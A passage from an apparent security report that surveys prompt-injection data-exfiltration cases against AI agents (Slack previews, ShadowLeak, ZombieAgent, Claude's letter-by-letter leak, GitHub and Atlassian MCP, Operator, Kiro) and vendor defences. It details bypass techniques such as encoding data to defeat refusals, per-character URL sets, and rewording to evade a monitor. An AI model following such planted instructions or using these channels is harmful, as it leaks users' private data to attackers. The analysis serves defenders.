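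Slack's developer guide *Unfurling links in messages* explains that the company's servers must fetch every URL in a message to find out what kind of content it leads to. Slack shows no preview if a page lacks the necessary description, but its servers have to request the page to find that out. A tester who sees no preview therefore can't conclude that Slack made no request, and should check the log of the server named in the link.

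Slack's servers make the request, so the outsider sees Slack's network address, not the employee's, and the request never passes through the company's firewall. If an app builds previews on the sender's or recipient's device, the request comes from that device's network, where a firewall could block it. When an assistant sends the message, the sender's device is the machine running the assistant.

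Controls in the assistant's own chat window have no effect on either kind of preview. A Content Security Policy applies to the user's browser, not to a preview server in another company's data centre. A warning shown before a link opens doesn't help either, because the preview loads without anyone opening the link. A check on the assistant's text can still work if the developer runs it before the message reaches the messaging app. After that, only the messaging app can block the request.

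People can also trigger the leak by being careful. Suppose an employee distrusts a link that an assistant has offered in a browser window and pastes it into Slack to ask a colleague about it. Slack previews links in users' messages by default, so the question itself sends the data. (Previews can also bring hidden instructions in, as the Silent Egress experiment showed; the section on listing an assistant's channels covers it.)

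### PromptArmor's test of agents and apps

How common such previews are depends on the combination of agent and app, which vendors rarely document. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* describes an attempt to gather this information from the public. In February 2026 the firm ran a website, AITextRisk.com, and participants could have their agents post links to it. If the messaging app fetched a preview, the site recorded the request and any data in the address.

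The log showed which program had made the request, such as Slack's or Telegram's preview software, but not which agent had written the message. PromptArmor therefore asked participants to "claim" their log entries and name the agent they had used. They could also report agents that had produced no preview.

In *AI Agents Leak Data via Messaging App Link Previews*, Apostol lists Microsoft Teams with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, and Slack with certain bots among the pairings that leaked data. PromptArmor itself singles out OpenClaw, an agent that people run themselves and talk to through messaging apps. OpenClaw was exposed when used through Telegram with the default settings. The clearest negative result came from the same pairing, where the experiment sent no data to the test site once the operator had turned previews off.

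The participants were self-selected, so the results cannot be used to estimate what share of agents is at risk. People who read a security firm's blog probably use different tools than most people do, and a popular pairing will collect more entries than a rare one even if both behave identically. One person may also have tested the same pairing several times. Participants reported the agents' names themselves, and might not have known that an administrator had changed a setting.

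A single logged request is enough to show that an app fetched a link and that a channel existed in that set-up. A report of no preview is much weaker evidence, because the app may have skipped the preview only that time. Slack, for example, does not expand a link that someone has shared in the same conversation within the past hour, or any link in a message that contains more than five links. A company whose own pairing was reported as safe should still repeat the test.

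The website tested the second half of the attack, from the posted link to the outside server. It did not also measure the first half, whether an agent would obey hidden instructions. That depends on the model and its defences, which is a reason to turn previews off even for an agent that has resisted every injection so far.

### Who can turn previews off

Several people can change how previews behave, but their settings do not all stop the request.

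| Setting | Who sets it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Slack: `unfurl_links` and `unfurl_media`, both false | The developer of the app that posts the message | Stops Slack from crawling links in that message |
| Slack: blocked websites | Workspace owners and administrators | Turns off previews for each listed site |
| Slack: personal preview preference | Each member | Hides previews from that member |
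| OpenClaw: `linkPreview` set to false for Telegram | Whoever runs the agent | Turns off previews of the agent's Telegram messages |

The two flags in the first row are the reliable way to control link previews in Slack. One covers pages that are mainly text and the other covers images, video and audio, so a developer who sets only one leaves the other kind of link exposed. Both flags apply to a single message, so the app has to include them every time it posts. Slack advises developers to consider doing this for messages from an LLM.

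Slack's guide contradicts itself about which links expand by default, which could lead a developer to leave out the flags. It says that Slack expands all links, but one of its examples shows a link to a text page that will not expand unless the developer asks for it. In 2024, Rehberger logged a request caused by a plain link posted without either flag. Setting both flags to false removes the doubt. Slack never expands a link whose visible label is part of its address, but this is no defence, because the model writes the label and an attacker can tell it to choose another.

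Blocking previews site by site gives administrators limited control over data leaks. Slack's *Manage link previews* explains how to block previews from a particular website, starting from a link that someone has already shared. This works for a site whose previews are a nuisance, but an attacker can use a domain that nobody has blocked, and the app's first request to it is enough to leak the data.

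The personal preview preference offers even less protection. Slack's *Share links and set preview preferences* describes it as a way to hide previews, and one member's setting is unlikely to control what Slack's servers fetch for a whole channel. Removing a preview by hand doesn't prevent the fetch either, because it has already happened by then.

In OpenClaw, the operator, who is often also the user, can turn off Telegram link previews by adding `linkPreview: false` to the Telegram section of the agent's configuration file. *Mainstream messaging*, part of OpenClaw's official documentation, still listed previews as on by default in August 2026, six months after PromptArmor's warning. The setting applies only to Telegram, so an operator who also connects the agent to Discord or Slack has to deal with previews there separately.

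PromptArmor says messaging companies should give developers control over previews, and agent developers should use that control or pass the choice to their users. It would also like messaging apps to allow separate preview settings for each chat, so that a company could keep previews in chats between colleagues and turn them off wherever an assistant posts.

### A coding agent that gained a channel from Slack

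The division of responsibility can fail when a connector sits between the agent and the app. Embrace The Red's *Security Advisory* describes a case involving Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and an MCP connector that Anthropic had published for posting to Slack. A developer asks Claude Code to analyse a source file that contains invisible instructions. The instructions lead the agent to read a file of secrets from the developer's computer and post a link containing the secrets to Slack. The connector leaves link previews on, so Slack fetches the link and sends the secrets to the attacker's server.

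The attacker never had to read the Slack channel. It could have been private, with the developer as its only member, and an auditor checking who could see the posts would have found no outsider. Without the connector, the same link printed in the developer's own terminal would normally not have been fetched until someone clicked it.

Snyk's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* (2025), an entry in a security firm's database, records the flaw as CVE-2025-34072 and lists no fixed version of the connector. The known remedy is to set the two flags in the connector's code, which neither a Slack administrator nor an ordinary Claude Code user would expect to edit. A company that approved Claude Code before anyone connected it to Slack would need to assess it again, even if Anthropic had not changed the agent.

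## Web pages and searches that the assistant requests

In the Slack case, Claude Code wrote the link and Slack's servers fetched it. Many assistants can do both because they have a fetch tool, which requests a web page and returns its text to the model. The request goes out even if no app displays the reply or previews the link, and no user clicks it.

Developers often call a tool that fetches web pages read-only. In *The Read-Only Lie*, a blog post about Anthropic's fetch tool, dyb objects that the term describes the request method, not the flow of information. If text on a page can influence which address the assistant requests, the site's owner can in effect ask the assistant a question and read the answer in the server's log.

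A search query also sends text out, but to the search company, whose logs an attacker normally can't read. That makes it a worse channel for theft than a page request, though it may still give private data to a company with no right to it. The results matter more, because when the assistant opens one, the page's owner can see that the assistant chose it. An attacker with several pages in the search engine's index could learn something from which of them the assistant finds and opens.

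### ShadowLeak: a request from OpenAI's servers

ChatGPT's Deep Research mode spends five to thirty minutes reading websites and documents, then writes a report. Users can connect it to Gmail and other services, so a single task may combine private mail with the open web. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes how the security firm's researchers used this combination in 2025 to extract personal data from a mailbox with one email.

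The email looked like ordinary office correspondence but contained instructions for the agent. These had no effect until the user asked Deep Research to go through the day's emails about a new employee. The agent then read the planted email and a genuine one from the personnel department, put the employee's name and home address into a URL on the researchers' server, and opened that URL. It did not ask for confirmation, and nothing on the screen showed the web request.

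At first, Deep Research refused plain instructions to send personal data to an outside web address, and it searched for the suspicious address online instead of opening it. Later versions worked some of the time, but the attack became reliable only when the researchers had the model encode the data before adding it to the address. Radware reports a 100% success rate with encoding but doesn't give the number of trials. According to Radware, encoding worked because the software making the request then received a string that looked harmless instead of a name and a street. If that is right, a filter that looks for personal data in outgoing addresses offers little protection, because the attacker chooses the encoding.

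The request went straight from OpenAI's data centre to the attacker's server, so the data never crossed the customer's network. The company's web gateway, laptop monitoring software and browser security policy therefore had nothing to inspect. The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent* quotes the researchers as saying that a business customer would find such a leak nearly impossible to detect. OpenAI presumably has a record of the request, so a customer who suspects a leak has to ask OpenAI for it.

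Radware called ShadowLeak the first purely server-side leak of sensitive data. Slack's preview servers had made comparable requests in Rehberger's 2024 test, but in ShadowLeak the assistant's own tool fetched the page.

OpenAI had been checking image addresses for eighteen months, since December 2023, but Radware found no comparable limit on the addresses that Deep Research, a newer product, could open directly. The attacker could therefore use any server.

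Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it by early August without telling the researchers, and marked it resolved on 3 September. A spokesperson confirmed the report to The Record and said the company continually improves its safeguards against prompt injection. Radware had seen no real attacks that used the flaw.

Radware suggests that customers remove hidden text from emails before the agent reads them, and monitor whether the agent's actions still fit the user's request. Removing hidden text takes little effort, but it doesn't stop visible instructions like those in EchoLeak. Monitoring could in principle catch more, but Radware was preparing to sell a monitoring product, and its report contains no measurements of how well monitoring works.

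### Antigravity: an approved site that logs requests for anyone

Data can still leak when an assistant is limited to visiting approved sites. Google's code editor Antigravity, whose AI agents write software, run commands and operate a web browser, has an allow-list for that browser. PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* (November 2025) shows how data got out despite the list.

A developer gives Google's Antigravity a link to an online guide and asks for help with an integration. The guide contains instructions in one-point type. Gemini, the Google model that runs Antigravity's agents, follows them. It collects pieces of the developer's code and the contents of a file of passwords and keys, adds them to a webhook.site address, and has a browser agent open that address. Anyone can create an address on webhook.site and watch the requests that arrive there, and Google had put the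 site on the default allow-list.

The approved Google domain in the Superhuman case had many uses, and a reviewer could easily have overlooked that it hosts forms. Webhook.site is designed to show people the requests it receives, so anyone who looked up each entry on Antigravity's list should have found the problem in minutes. Developers use the service for testing, which is probably why it was on the list.

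Another control failed in the same demonstration. By default, Antigravity stops Gemini's file reader from opening files that a project excludes from version control. The file of keys was one of these, but Gemini printed its contents with a terminal command, which the setting did not cover.

The attack works only if the developer has turned on the browser tools, but PromptArmor says it found three further leaks that don't need them. PromptArmor accepted the recommended settings, which let the agent decide when to ask for human review. A developer watching the agent might notice something odd, but Antigravity's design encourages people to run several agents at once and check on them occasionally.

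Google warns new users about data exfiltration. PromptArmor took this warning as proof that Google already knew of the risk, and published without first reporting the flaw to Google privately. There is therefore no reply from Google to weigh against the findings. The warning doesn't explain why webhook.site was on a list meant to reduce the risk.

Editing the list would not have been enough. In June 2026, seven months after PromptArmor's report, Odson and Morris published *Faking the Pipeline*, which describes a leak from Antigravity that combines its terminal, its ability to read web pages and its display of images in the chat.

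### Rovo: web search off, page requests still on

An administrator may prefer to turn web access off altogether. Atlassian offers a setting that seems to do this for Rovo, the assistant in the RovoBlast case. The setting is labelled "Enable web search" and applies to the whole organisation.

PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*, from August 2026, shows a leak that occurs while that setting is off. A user uploads a file that contains hidden instructions and asks Rovo to organise tickets in Jira, Atlassian's program for tracking work. Rovo searches Jira and Confluence, where the company keeps its documents. It then adds what it found to an address on the attacker's site and opens that address with its URL retrieval tool. The attacker reads the tickets and documents in the site's log.

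The data leaves through that retrieval tool and not through a search. Rovo uses the tool to open search results, and the setting fails to remove it when an administrator turns search off. The tool also accepts any address that Rovo has composed. No person has to approve the request, and a user who reopens the chat later sees only the suggested ticket changes. (Rovo also displays Markdown images, which PromptArmor lists as a second way out.)

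An administrator could reasonably take "web search off" to mean that Rovo can't reach the web, and an audit based on the settings page would record the channel as closed. A better check, which takes a few minutes, is to turn the setting off, ask Rovo to open an unused address on a server the company owns, and look in that server's log. An entry for that address shows that Rovo can still open web pages. A missing entry is weaker evidence that it can't, since the model may have declined that particular request.

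PromptArmor reported the flaws on 23 May. Atlassian thanked the firm and assigned a case number, but then sent nothing further for more than two months, despite several reminders. Rovo was still vulnerable when PromptArmor published.

### OpenAI's check against a public index

An assistant limited to approved sites can still leak data, because an approved site may forward requests or let outsiders read them. OpenAI and Anthropic have adopted rules that apply to complete URLs instead of whole sites. The two companies' rules differ and can be bypassed in different ways.

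OpenAI uses a crawler that discovers web pages much as a search engine does and records public addresses without access to anyone's conversations, accounts or personal data. Before ChatGPT opens an address automatically, OpenAI's software checks whether the crawler has already recorded that exact address. If it has, the page or image loads. If not, OpenAI either tells the agent to try another website or shows the user a warning that the link is unverified and may include information from the conversation.

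An address recorded independently of a conversation is unlikely to contain the user's secrets. The crawler might well have recorded a weather page whose address ends in `city=Leeds`, but it won't have recorded the same address with somebody's password in place of the city, because nobody has published it.

The rule also deals with the redirects that weaken lists of trusted sites. An attacker can abuse a trusted site's redirect by composing an address that names the attacker's server and includes the stolen data. That address isn't in the index, so ChatGPT doesn't open it. An indexed page may still redirect somewhere unexpected, but its server has received no private data to pass on.

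OpenAI's one stated guarantee is to prevent the agent from "quietly leaking user-specific data through the URL itself" when it fetches something. The word "quietly" excludes cases where users read the warning and open the link anyway. OpenAI does not promise that pages are trustworthy or free of hidden instructions. Rehberger writes in Embrace The Red that, as far as he understands, ChatGPT treats any address the user types as safe for the rest of that session.

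The company describes the method more fully in a paper, *Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents*. Rehberger welcomed the method as a significant improvement but said it does not solve the problem. According to him, the company acknowledges in the paper that the check can be bypassed with a technique he described in 2023, in which the attacker uses a separate address for each letter. Every address can be public and free of private data while the order in which the assistant opens them spells out a secret.

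### Anthropic's rule against composed addresses

Anthropic asks where the assistant got the address. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, a guide for developers who build on Claude, says that Claude may not construct addresses itself. It may fetch only those that have already appeared in the conversation, in one of these places:

- a message from the user
- the result of a tool that the developer's own software runs
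- the result of an earlier web search or web fetch

The check is ordinary code and doesn't depend on Claude recognising an attack. If an attacker instructs Claude to add the user's recent answers to a web address and open it, the check blocks the request because the combined address doesn't appear in any earlier message or result.

Anthropic's rule guarantees less than OpenAI's in one respect. An attacker has to get pages into OpenAI's index before an attack, but under Anthropic's rule a page that Claude has just read can supply any number of new addresses.

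| | OpenAI's check | Anthropic's rule |
|---|---|---|
| What makes an address acceptable | The crawler has seen it, or the user typed it | It appeared in the conversation, in a permitted place |
| What the rule keeps out | Addresses that contain unpublished data | Addresses that only the model has written |
| What an attacker can still supply | Addresses already in the index | Links in anything Claude reads from a permitted place |

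Anthropic warns of "residual risk" and advises developers to use the tool only in trusted environments or with data that isn't sensitive. Developers can turn it off, limit the number of requests or list the permitted domains. The guide warns that a domain name spelled with a Cyrillic letter can look identical to the real one. The tool rejects addresses longer than 250 characters, which limits how much data one address could contain if it got past the other checks.

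Anthropic's newer documentation, as of November 2026, describes a gap in the rule. If a developer gives Claude a tool that runs code, Claude can write a program that prints an address. The address then appears in a tool result, so by default Claude may fetch it, even though Claude composed it. An error message that quotes Claude's input has the same effect.

Developers can close this gap with a setting named `url_sources`, which can exclude the results of particular tools or of all tools. Any tool added later counts as a permitted source if developers list the tools to exclude, but not if they list only the tools they trust.

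The newer tool also refuses addresses that seem to contain a password or API key, unless the credential appears in the user's text or in the developer's standing instructions to Claude. This may catch a careless attempt to steal a key, but it is less effective if the key is encoded and doesn't help if the key is sent one character at a time.

### ZombieAgent and the Claude case

After ShadowLeak, OpenAI first adopted a rule much like Anthropic's. ChatGPT could open an address exactly as given but could not add anything to it. Radware's *ZombieAgent*, published in January 2026, reports a way around that rule.

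The researchers sent an email that contained a ready-made web address for each letter and digit, plus one for a space. When the user later asked ChatGPT to do something with Gmail, it read the email, found the private data it was told to look for and opened the matching addresses one after another, without modifying them. The researchers then read the text from the server's log of the addresses ChatGPT had opened.

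Radware reported the flaw on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December. Radware does not describe the fix, but *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*, a news article from January 2026, reports that ChatGPT now opens a link from an email only if the link appears in a well-known public index or the user has supplied it. This blocks addresses the attacker has just created, but not those already in the index. Embrace The Red points out that an ordinary blog may already have 36 indexed pages, enough to represent each letter and digit.

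A similar leak affected Claude in July 2026. Willison (2026) summarises Ayush Paul's work in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets*. Paul had noticed that Claude could follow links inside pages it had fetched, and he built a site with instructions for visiting assistants to spell out the user's name by following one link per letter. Each page supplied the links for the next letter. Claude had details about Paul in its memory of earlier conversations, and the site's log recorded his name, employer and home city.

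Claude obeyed the rule throughout, because every address came from a page it had just fetched. dyb adds that Paul had never told Claude his home city; Claude inferred it from the name of a school hackathon. A filter that compared outgoing text with the stored memories would therefore have missed the city, even if it could join the separate letters.

The site showed the instructions only to visitors whose software identified itself as Claude's. A person who opened the same link in a browser would have seen nothing wrong, so people can't tell what an assistant will read there by inspecting the page themselves.

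Anthropic told Paul that it had already found the problem internally, and did not pay him a reward. It fixed the problem by stopping the fetch tool from opening links in the pages it fetches. As a result, Claude can no longer work through a manual or a long article by following its links.

The July repair does not seem to cover everything developers build with Claude. Anthropic's newer documentation still lists earlier fetch results among the sources that the developer version of the tool accepts by default. Developers can exclude them with `url_sources`, but those who assume the repair covers their products may not know they need to.

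Tencent Zhuque Lab's *Why AI Agent’s Memory Becomes Attacker’s Data Goldmine* (2026) reproduced the method on its own test agent, using an API key instead of a name and 37 symbols instead of 27. The whole key reached the server's log, with one or two seconds between requests. At that speed, a 20-character key takes less than a minute. The test shows that the method works on random characters as well as names, but not how often a well-defended model would comply, because the lab had told its agent to follow instructions on web pages.

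### How much the choice of an address conveys

Both vendors stopped the assistant from putting private text into an address. Under either rule, the assistant can still choose which permitted address to request, and the amount of information in that choice is easy to calculate.

A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Choosing between two addresses conveys one bit, choosing among four conveys two, and choosing among N equally available addresses conveys

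log₂ N bits.

A request to one of 36 addresses, one for each letter and digit, conveys log₂ 36, or about 5.17 bits. The same formula gives dyb's figures for the Claude case. Paul's pages offered 27 links, so each request carried about 4.75 bits, and roughly 30 requests carried about 143 bits.

A random key of 20 characters, each one of 36 symbols, contains 20 × 5.17, or about 103 bits. With 36 addresses, one for each symbol, an attacker can convey it in 20 requests. Using fewer requests takes more addresses. One address for every pair of characters makes 36 × 36 = 1,296 addresses, and each request then carries 10.34 bits, so ten requests are enough. One for every group of three makes 46,656 addresses but still requires seven requests. Rehberger suggests that an attacker could use thousands of addresses. A set that large is harder to get indexed, and the planted text has to tell the model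 what each address stands for, which gives the model more chances to make mistakes.

Many valuable secrets are much shorter than a key. A four-digit PIN contains about 13.3 bits and can be sent in three requests, each to one of 36 addresses. Whether a company intends to accept a takeover offer is a single bit, so the assistant can reveal it by requesting one of two public pages, and no rule about the form of an address can prevent that.

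### Caching, repeat visits and request limits

Embrace The Red proposes two measures against the letter-by-letter method. The fetch tool could keep a copy of each page for at least a few minutes, so that a second request for the same address doesn't reach the attacker's server. Or the vendor could forbid the agent to visit the same address twice in one session. Rehberger had not tested whether ChatGPT does either.

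Either measure breaks the simplest version of the attack, because most words and keys repeat a character. How much it reduces the total depends on whether the attacker can see the order of the requests.

If the order of requests is visible, the assistant can visit all 36 addresses in 36 × 35 × 34 × … × 1 different orders, or about 3.7 × 10⁴¹. That is 138 bits, and allowing the assistant to stop early adds fewer than two more. So even with a ban on repeat visits, 36 addresses can in theory convey the whole 103-bit key, using 23 requests instead of 20. The assistant would have to convert the key into an ordering of addresses, which is much harder than spelling it out, but a model that can run code could probably do it.

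If the attacker cannot see the order of the requests, they learn only which addresses the assistant visited. Each of the 36 addresses was either visited or not, so the session can leak at most 36 bits. That is too few for the key but enough for a date of birth and a four-digit PIN.

The order of requests is difficult to hide in practice. An agent that reads each page before it requests the next sends its requests one at a time, and the server's log records when each arrived. In Tencent Zhuque Lab's log, the characters appeared in order. Requests from a browser, however, may arrive out of sequence, as Rehberger observed in 2023.

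An attacker can also make the order of the requests irrelevant. ZombieAgent uses a separate address for each character in each position, so that one address means "a in first place" and another means "a in second place". With 36 possible characters, a 20-character key requires preparing 36 × 20 = 720 addresses, and the assistant visits 20 of them once each.

| Permitted addresses | Repeat visits reach the server | Order visible | Requests for a 20-character key |
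|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | Yes | Yes | 20 |
| 1,296 | Yes | Yes | 10 |
| 36 | No | Yes | 23 |
| 36 | No | No | Impossible in one session |
| 720, one for each symbol in each position | No | No | 20 |

A ban on repeat visits would not have stopped the Claude leak either, because every step led to a new address. The ban works best together with an index like OpenAI's, because the attacker then has to prepare each extra address in advance.

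Anthropic's fetch tool caches pages by default, mainly to improve speed. Anthropic says it manages the cache automatically and may change how caching works, so developers can't treat it as a security measure. Newer versions let developers turn caching off to get fresh pages, which also lets repeated requests reach the outside server again. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which Willison describes as limiting outbound requests, relies on cached pages for protection (see the section on how vendors decide which channels to close).

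A limit on the number of requests is cruder but works well against long secrets. To convey the 20-character key in five requests, the assistant would have to choose each time from 36⁴, or about 1.7 million, addresses. With only a thousand addresses to choose from, five requests carry about 50 bits, roughly half the key. Anthropic offers such a limit, `max_uses`, but sets none by default. According to the newer documentation, the limit applies to a single turn, so the count starts again with the user's next message.

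A per-session limit also doesn't cap the total amount leaked if the attack persists into later sessions. Radware got ChatGPT to store instructions in its memory after the user shared a single file. From then on, ChatGPT carried out the leak before answering each message, even in new chats. A channel that leaks 36 bits per session could deliver the 103-bit key in three sessions.

Vendors could also watch for the attack's pattern. dyb suggests an alarm for a rapid series of requests to one site, each with an address one character longer than the last. The Claude case fits this pattern, but ZombieAgent's addresses did not grow longer, and an attacker who knew of the alarm could also avoid the pattern.

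dyb's other suggestion is to let the assistant follow links only on sites that the user has named in that conversation. It costs the user one confirmation and stops a planted email or document from sending the assistant to a new site. It would not have helped in Paul's demonstration if the user had asked Claude to look at the coffee shop's website, since the site the user named was the attacker's. For an assistant with access to confidential mail, it is safer to restrict the fetch tool to a few domains whose owners may see what the assistant requests, or to remove the tool during any task that reads the mail.

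## Tool calls that write where an outsider can read

An assistant without a fetch tool may still be able to change records in other services. Through a connector to a service such as GitHub or Jira, it can open a ticket, add a comment or edit a file. Developers usually name these tools after the job they do, so a list of tools may include "create pull request" and "add comment" but nothing called "send". A comment still reaches everyone who can read the page it's on.

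This route gives an attacker some advantages over a web request. The data goes to a service the company already uses, so an allow-list of destinations lets it through. The attacker needs no server, only permission to read the page. A comment can also hold far more text than a web address.

### GitHub: private details in a public pull request

GitHub stores software projects in public or private repositories. Anyone can usually file an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository. In *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), the security firm Invariant Labs describes how it used such an issue to get private data out through GitHub's official MCP server, the program that connects assistants to a GitHub account.

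The researchers set up an account with several private repositories and one public one, which held a simple Pacman game. On the public repository, they filed an issue that contained instructions for an assistant. The account's owner then asked Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues. Claude read the private repositories and opened a pull request (a proposed change to a project's files) on the public one. The request's text, which anyone on the internet could read, included the owner's salary, their plan to move to South America, and the names of private projects.

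Willison points out that this one server supplied all three parts of the lethal trifecta. An auditor who looked only for dangerous combinations of connectors would have missed the risk.

Invariant Labs found no flaw in the server's code and concluded that GitHub could not solve the problem alone. The user was entitled to make every call Claude made. The firm recommends a rule, enforced outside the model, that limits an agent to one repository per session. In the demonstration, this rule would have stopped Claude at the first private repository. But the rule compares GitHub calls only with each other. McHugh cites an attack called IdentityMesh that posted a private email's contents as a public comment on a GitHub issue, which an agent could do without accessing a second repository.

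Eleven weeks after the report, GitHub (2025) announced that its server would scan tool calls involving public repositories for secrets, such as passwords and keys. It warned that the scan does not stop leaks of other data. A salary or a plan to move abroad has no recognisable format, so the scan would probably have missed the data leaked in the demonstration.

### Atlassian: data written into the attacker's own ticket

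An attacker may be able to read a page that isn't public. Companies use Atlassian's Jira Service Management to handle support requests, and the outside customer who files a ticket can read the replies. In *PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian's Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, Waizel, Attiya and Bamberger (2025) of the security company Cato Networks showed how an attacker could use this access against the company handling the ticket.

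The attacker files a ticket that contains hidden instructions. A support engineer later processes it using Claude Sonnet connected to Atlassian's MCP server. Claude follows the instructions with the engineer's permissions, collects internal data from the company's Jira system and writes it into the ticket. The attacker then reads the data in the ticket, without ever connecting to the MCP server. The researchers add that an ordinary web search turns up many companies' support portals where an attacker could try this.

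Atlassian had advertised the server as keeping data secure and within permissions, according to a passage Willison quotes. The attack broke no permission, because the engineer was allowed to read the internal data and to write in the ticket. Such permissions control reading and writing separately, so they don't control whether text from an internal page may end up in a customer's ticket.

Cato's report presents the risk as one that any similar design would share, and includes no reply from Atlassian. In a later announcement, Atlassian listed controls that let administrators choose which AI programs may connect and review logs of what those programs do, and promised "deeper guardrails over time". Restricting which programs connect would not have helped here if the engineer was using an approved one, and the logs could show what had leaked only after it happened.

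Cato advises customers to block calls to tools that create, add or edit something, or to raise an alert on them, and sells a product that does this. Blocking these calls would have stopped the leak, but it would also have prevented the assistant from updating tickets. An alert is weaker because the attacker may read the ticket before anyone reads the alert.

### Operator: a web form that sends every keystroke

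OpenAI's Operator, an agent released as a preview in early 2025, used a web browser as a person does, by looking at pages, clicking and typing. It had no connector to GitHub or Jira, but users logged in to their accounts through that browser, so Operator could reach anything those accounts displayed.

Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Operator* describes how Johann Rehberger got personal details out of Operator. He had noticed that it often asked for confirmation before submitting a form but hardly ever before typing, so he built a web page with a text box that sent its contents to his server as Operator typed. Many ordinary websites also transmit text before the visitor submits it, for example to save a draft.

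Rehberger put instructions in a GitHub issue and asked Operator to look at it. Operator followed a link to his page, opened the settings page of an account where the user was logged in, copied a private email address and pasted it into a text box on Rehberger's page. The same method worked on several other sites, including Booking.com, where it exposed a home address and phone number. The pasted text went to a server where only the owner could read it, although anyone watching would have seen Operator fill in the box without submitting the form.

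Willison records that when OpenAI launched Operator, it said the model had recognised all but one of the prompt injections in an early internal test, and that a second model would pause the agent if it detected suspicious content. Rehberger triggered this monitor in some of his tests, but he often succeeded after rewording the instructions and trying again a few days later.

Rehberger sent OpenAI the details about three weeks before he published. The demonstrations worked quite reliably for the first two weeks, and then this particular attack stopped working. He did not learn what OpenAI had changed, so it is unclear whether the company had closed the route or only learned to recognise his version of the attack.

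### Kiro: a settings file that caused a web request

In a case that became public in August 2026, the AI agent built into Kiro, Amazon's code editor, wrote only to the user's own computer. Researchers found the prompt injection flaw on 11 December 2025 and reported it to Amazon the same day, according to Mindgard's *Amazon Kiro IDE Data Exfiltration via Filename Prompt Injection*. The injected instructions were in the name of a folder inside a software project, according to AVID (2026), a public database of AI vulnerabilities.

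The Hacker News' *Amazon Kiro Prompt Injection Can Exfiltrate Sensitive Data Through Kiro Powers* (2026) quotes Mindgard's account of what happened next:

1. The developer opens the project through its workspace file and sends the agent a message, which can be about anything.
2. The agent takes the planted text for instructions and reads sensitive information on the computer.
3. The agent writes that information into Kiro's configuration.
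4. Another part of Kiro acts on the changed configuration and sends the information to the attacker's server.

Kiro Powers, a feature for adding bundles of tools and guidance, made the request, so the agent itself did not have to contact anyone. Mindgard's title mentions "registry fetching", so the agent probably wrote in the address of a registry, a catalogue of such bundles, and included the stolen data in that address.

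The attack worked whether or not the developer had marked the project as trusted. Mindgard tested it on version 0.7.45 for Windows. Amazon told The Hacker News that it had fixed the problem in its 15 January update, five weeks after the report, and advised customers to install the latest version.

AWS (2025), Amazon's cloud division, described an earlier flaw in which injected instructions used Kiro's settings files to run code without the user's confirmation, and released a new version on 1 August 2025. In June 2026 Amazon fixed another flaw that involved writes to files Kiro acts on automatically. An auditor should therefore treat permission to change an editor's settings as permission to do whatever those settings can make the editor do.

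### Who can see the side effect?

Asking who can see a tool call's side effect, meaning whatever the call changes, is more useful than going by the tool's name, which would have been a poor guide in all of these cases. Similar tools may write a note in a private notebook and a comment on a public page, but an attacker can read only the comment.

OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, a help page for a stricter ChatGPT security setting, applies this test to apps, OpenAI's term for connected services. The resulting grades are advice to administrators of company workspaces, who choose which apps and actions their members can use. The section on how vendors decide which channels to close covers the rest of the setting.

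| App action | Grade | OpenAI's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Read or write, untrusted app | High risk | Administrators should enable only apps they trust |
| Write, trusted app, broad or uncertain visibility | High risk | The administrator can't confirm that an attacker won't see the side effect |
| Write, trusted app, limited visibility | Medium risk | There is a side effect, but only trusted people should see it |
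| Read, trusted app | Medium risk | The action writes nothing, but can supply data for an attacker to steal |
| Read from an index the administrator manages | Medium risk | There are fewer live requests to the provider, but the data can still leak |

OpenAI gives nothing on the page a "low" grade, but it considers a read from a trusted app less risky than a write because a read gives an attacker data to steal without a way to get it out. This is a sound reason to rank reads lower, though it also means the risk of a read depends on which other tools are switched on.

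A tool with uncertain visibility is rightly graded high until someone shows that outsiders can't read what it writes. Few administrators know everyone who can read a given project board, since it may include contractors, guests and former partners. Assuming that outsiders can read the board is safer, because an administrator who is wrong loses a convenient tool rather than risking the release of data that nobody can get back.

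Applying the grades to a real connector is harder, because one tool can belong in two rows. GitHub's tool for opening pull requests can write to a private or a public repository, depending on the repository name in the call. Unless ordinary code restricts it to private repositories, the administrator must give the whole tool the high grade. The same goes for a Jira tool that can write both internal notes and replies to customers.

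The test also needs a broad definition of "side effect" that includes later effects of the write. Only the developer could see Kiro's configuration file, so an administrator who considered only who could read the file would have graded the write as medium at most. However, the outsider saw what Kiro did with the file afterwards. Similarly, Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email only the user's own inbox without approval, but opening such a message could send data out (see the section on files, messages and logs).

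### Reads that deliver data, and permissions that change

A tool call that only reads can also leak data, because whoever runs the service receives the search terms or other parameters. If an outsider runs a company-information service, a request for one firm's accounts may reveal a planned takeover. OpenAI's grading covers this case by putting even reads from untrusted apps in the high-risk group, though the help page doesn't explain why.

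However, trusting the app's maker is not quite enough. A customer who trusted Atlassian would have graded Rovo's URL retrieval tool as medium, although it could deliver data to an attacker's site. For each read action, the administrator should find out where the parameters go. They leave the company if the tool passes the query to another supplier or opens an address from the results, but not if it searches only the company's own records.

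An attack can also arrive in the data a tool reads. Willison records a case in which the security firm Zenity Labs targeted developers who had connected the code editor Cursor to Jira. Many companies automatically turn customers' support emails into Jira tickets, so a stranger could email instructions that the developer's agent would then read. Cursor replied that this was a known issue and that users should review each MCP server and use only those with trusted content. This advice is hard to follow because even a company that trusts Jira completely may have tickets written by strangers.

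Who can read what an assistant writes may depend on whose account it uses. PromptArmor found that the allow-list for Anthropic's Claude Cowork included Anthropic's own file-storage service. An attacker could supply a key to their own Anthropic account and have Claude upload the user's files there. Allowing only trustworthy services doesn't prevent this, so an administrator also has to check that a write action works only with the company's own credentials.

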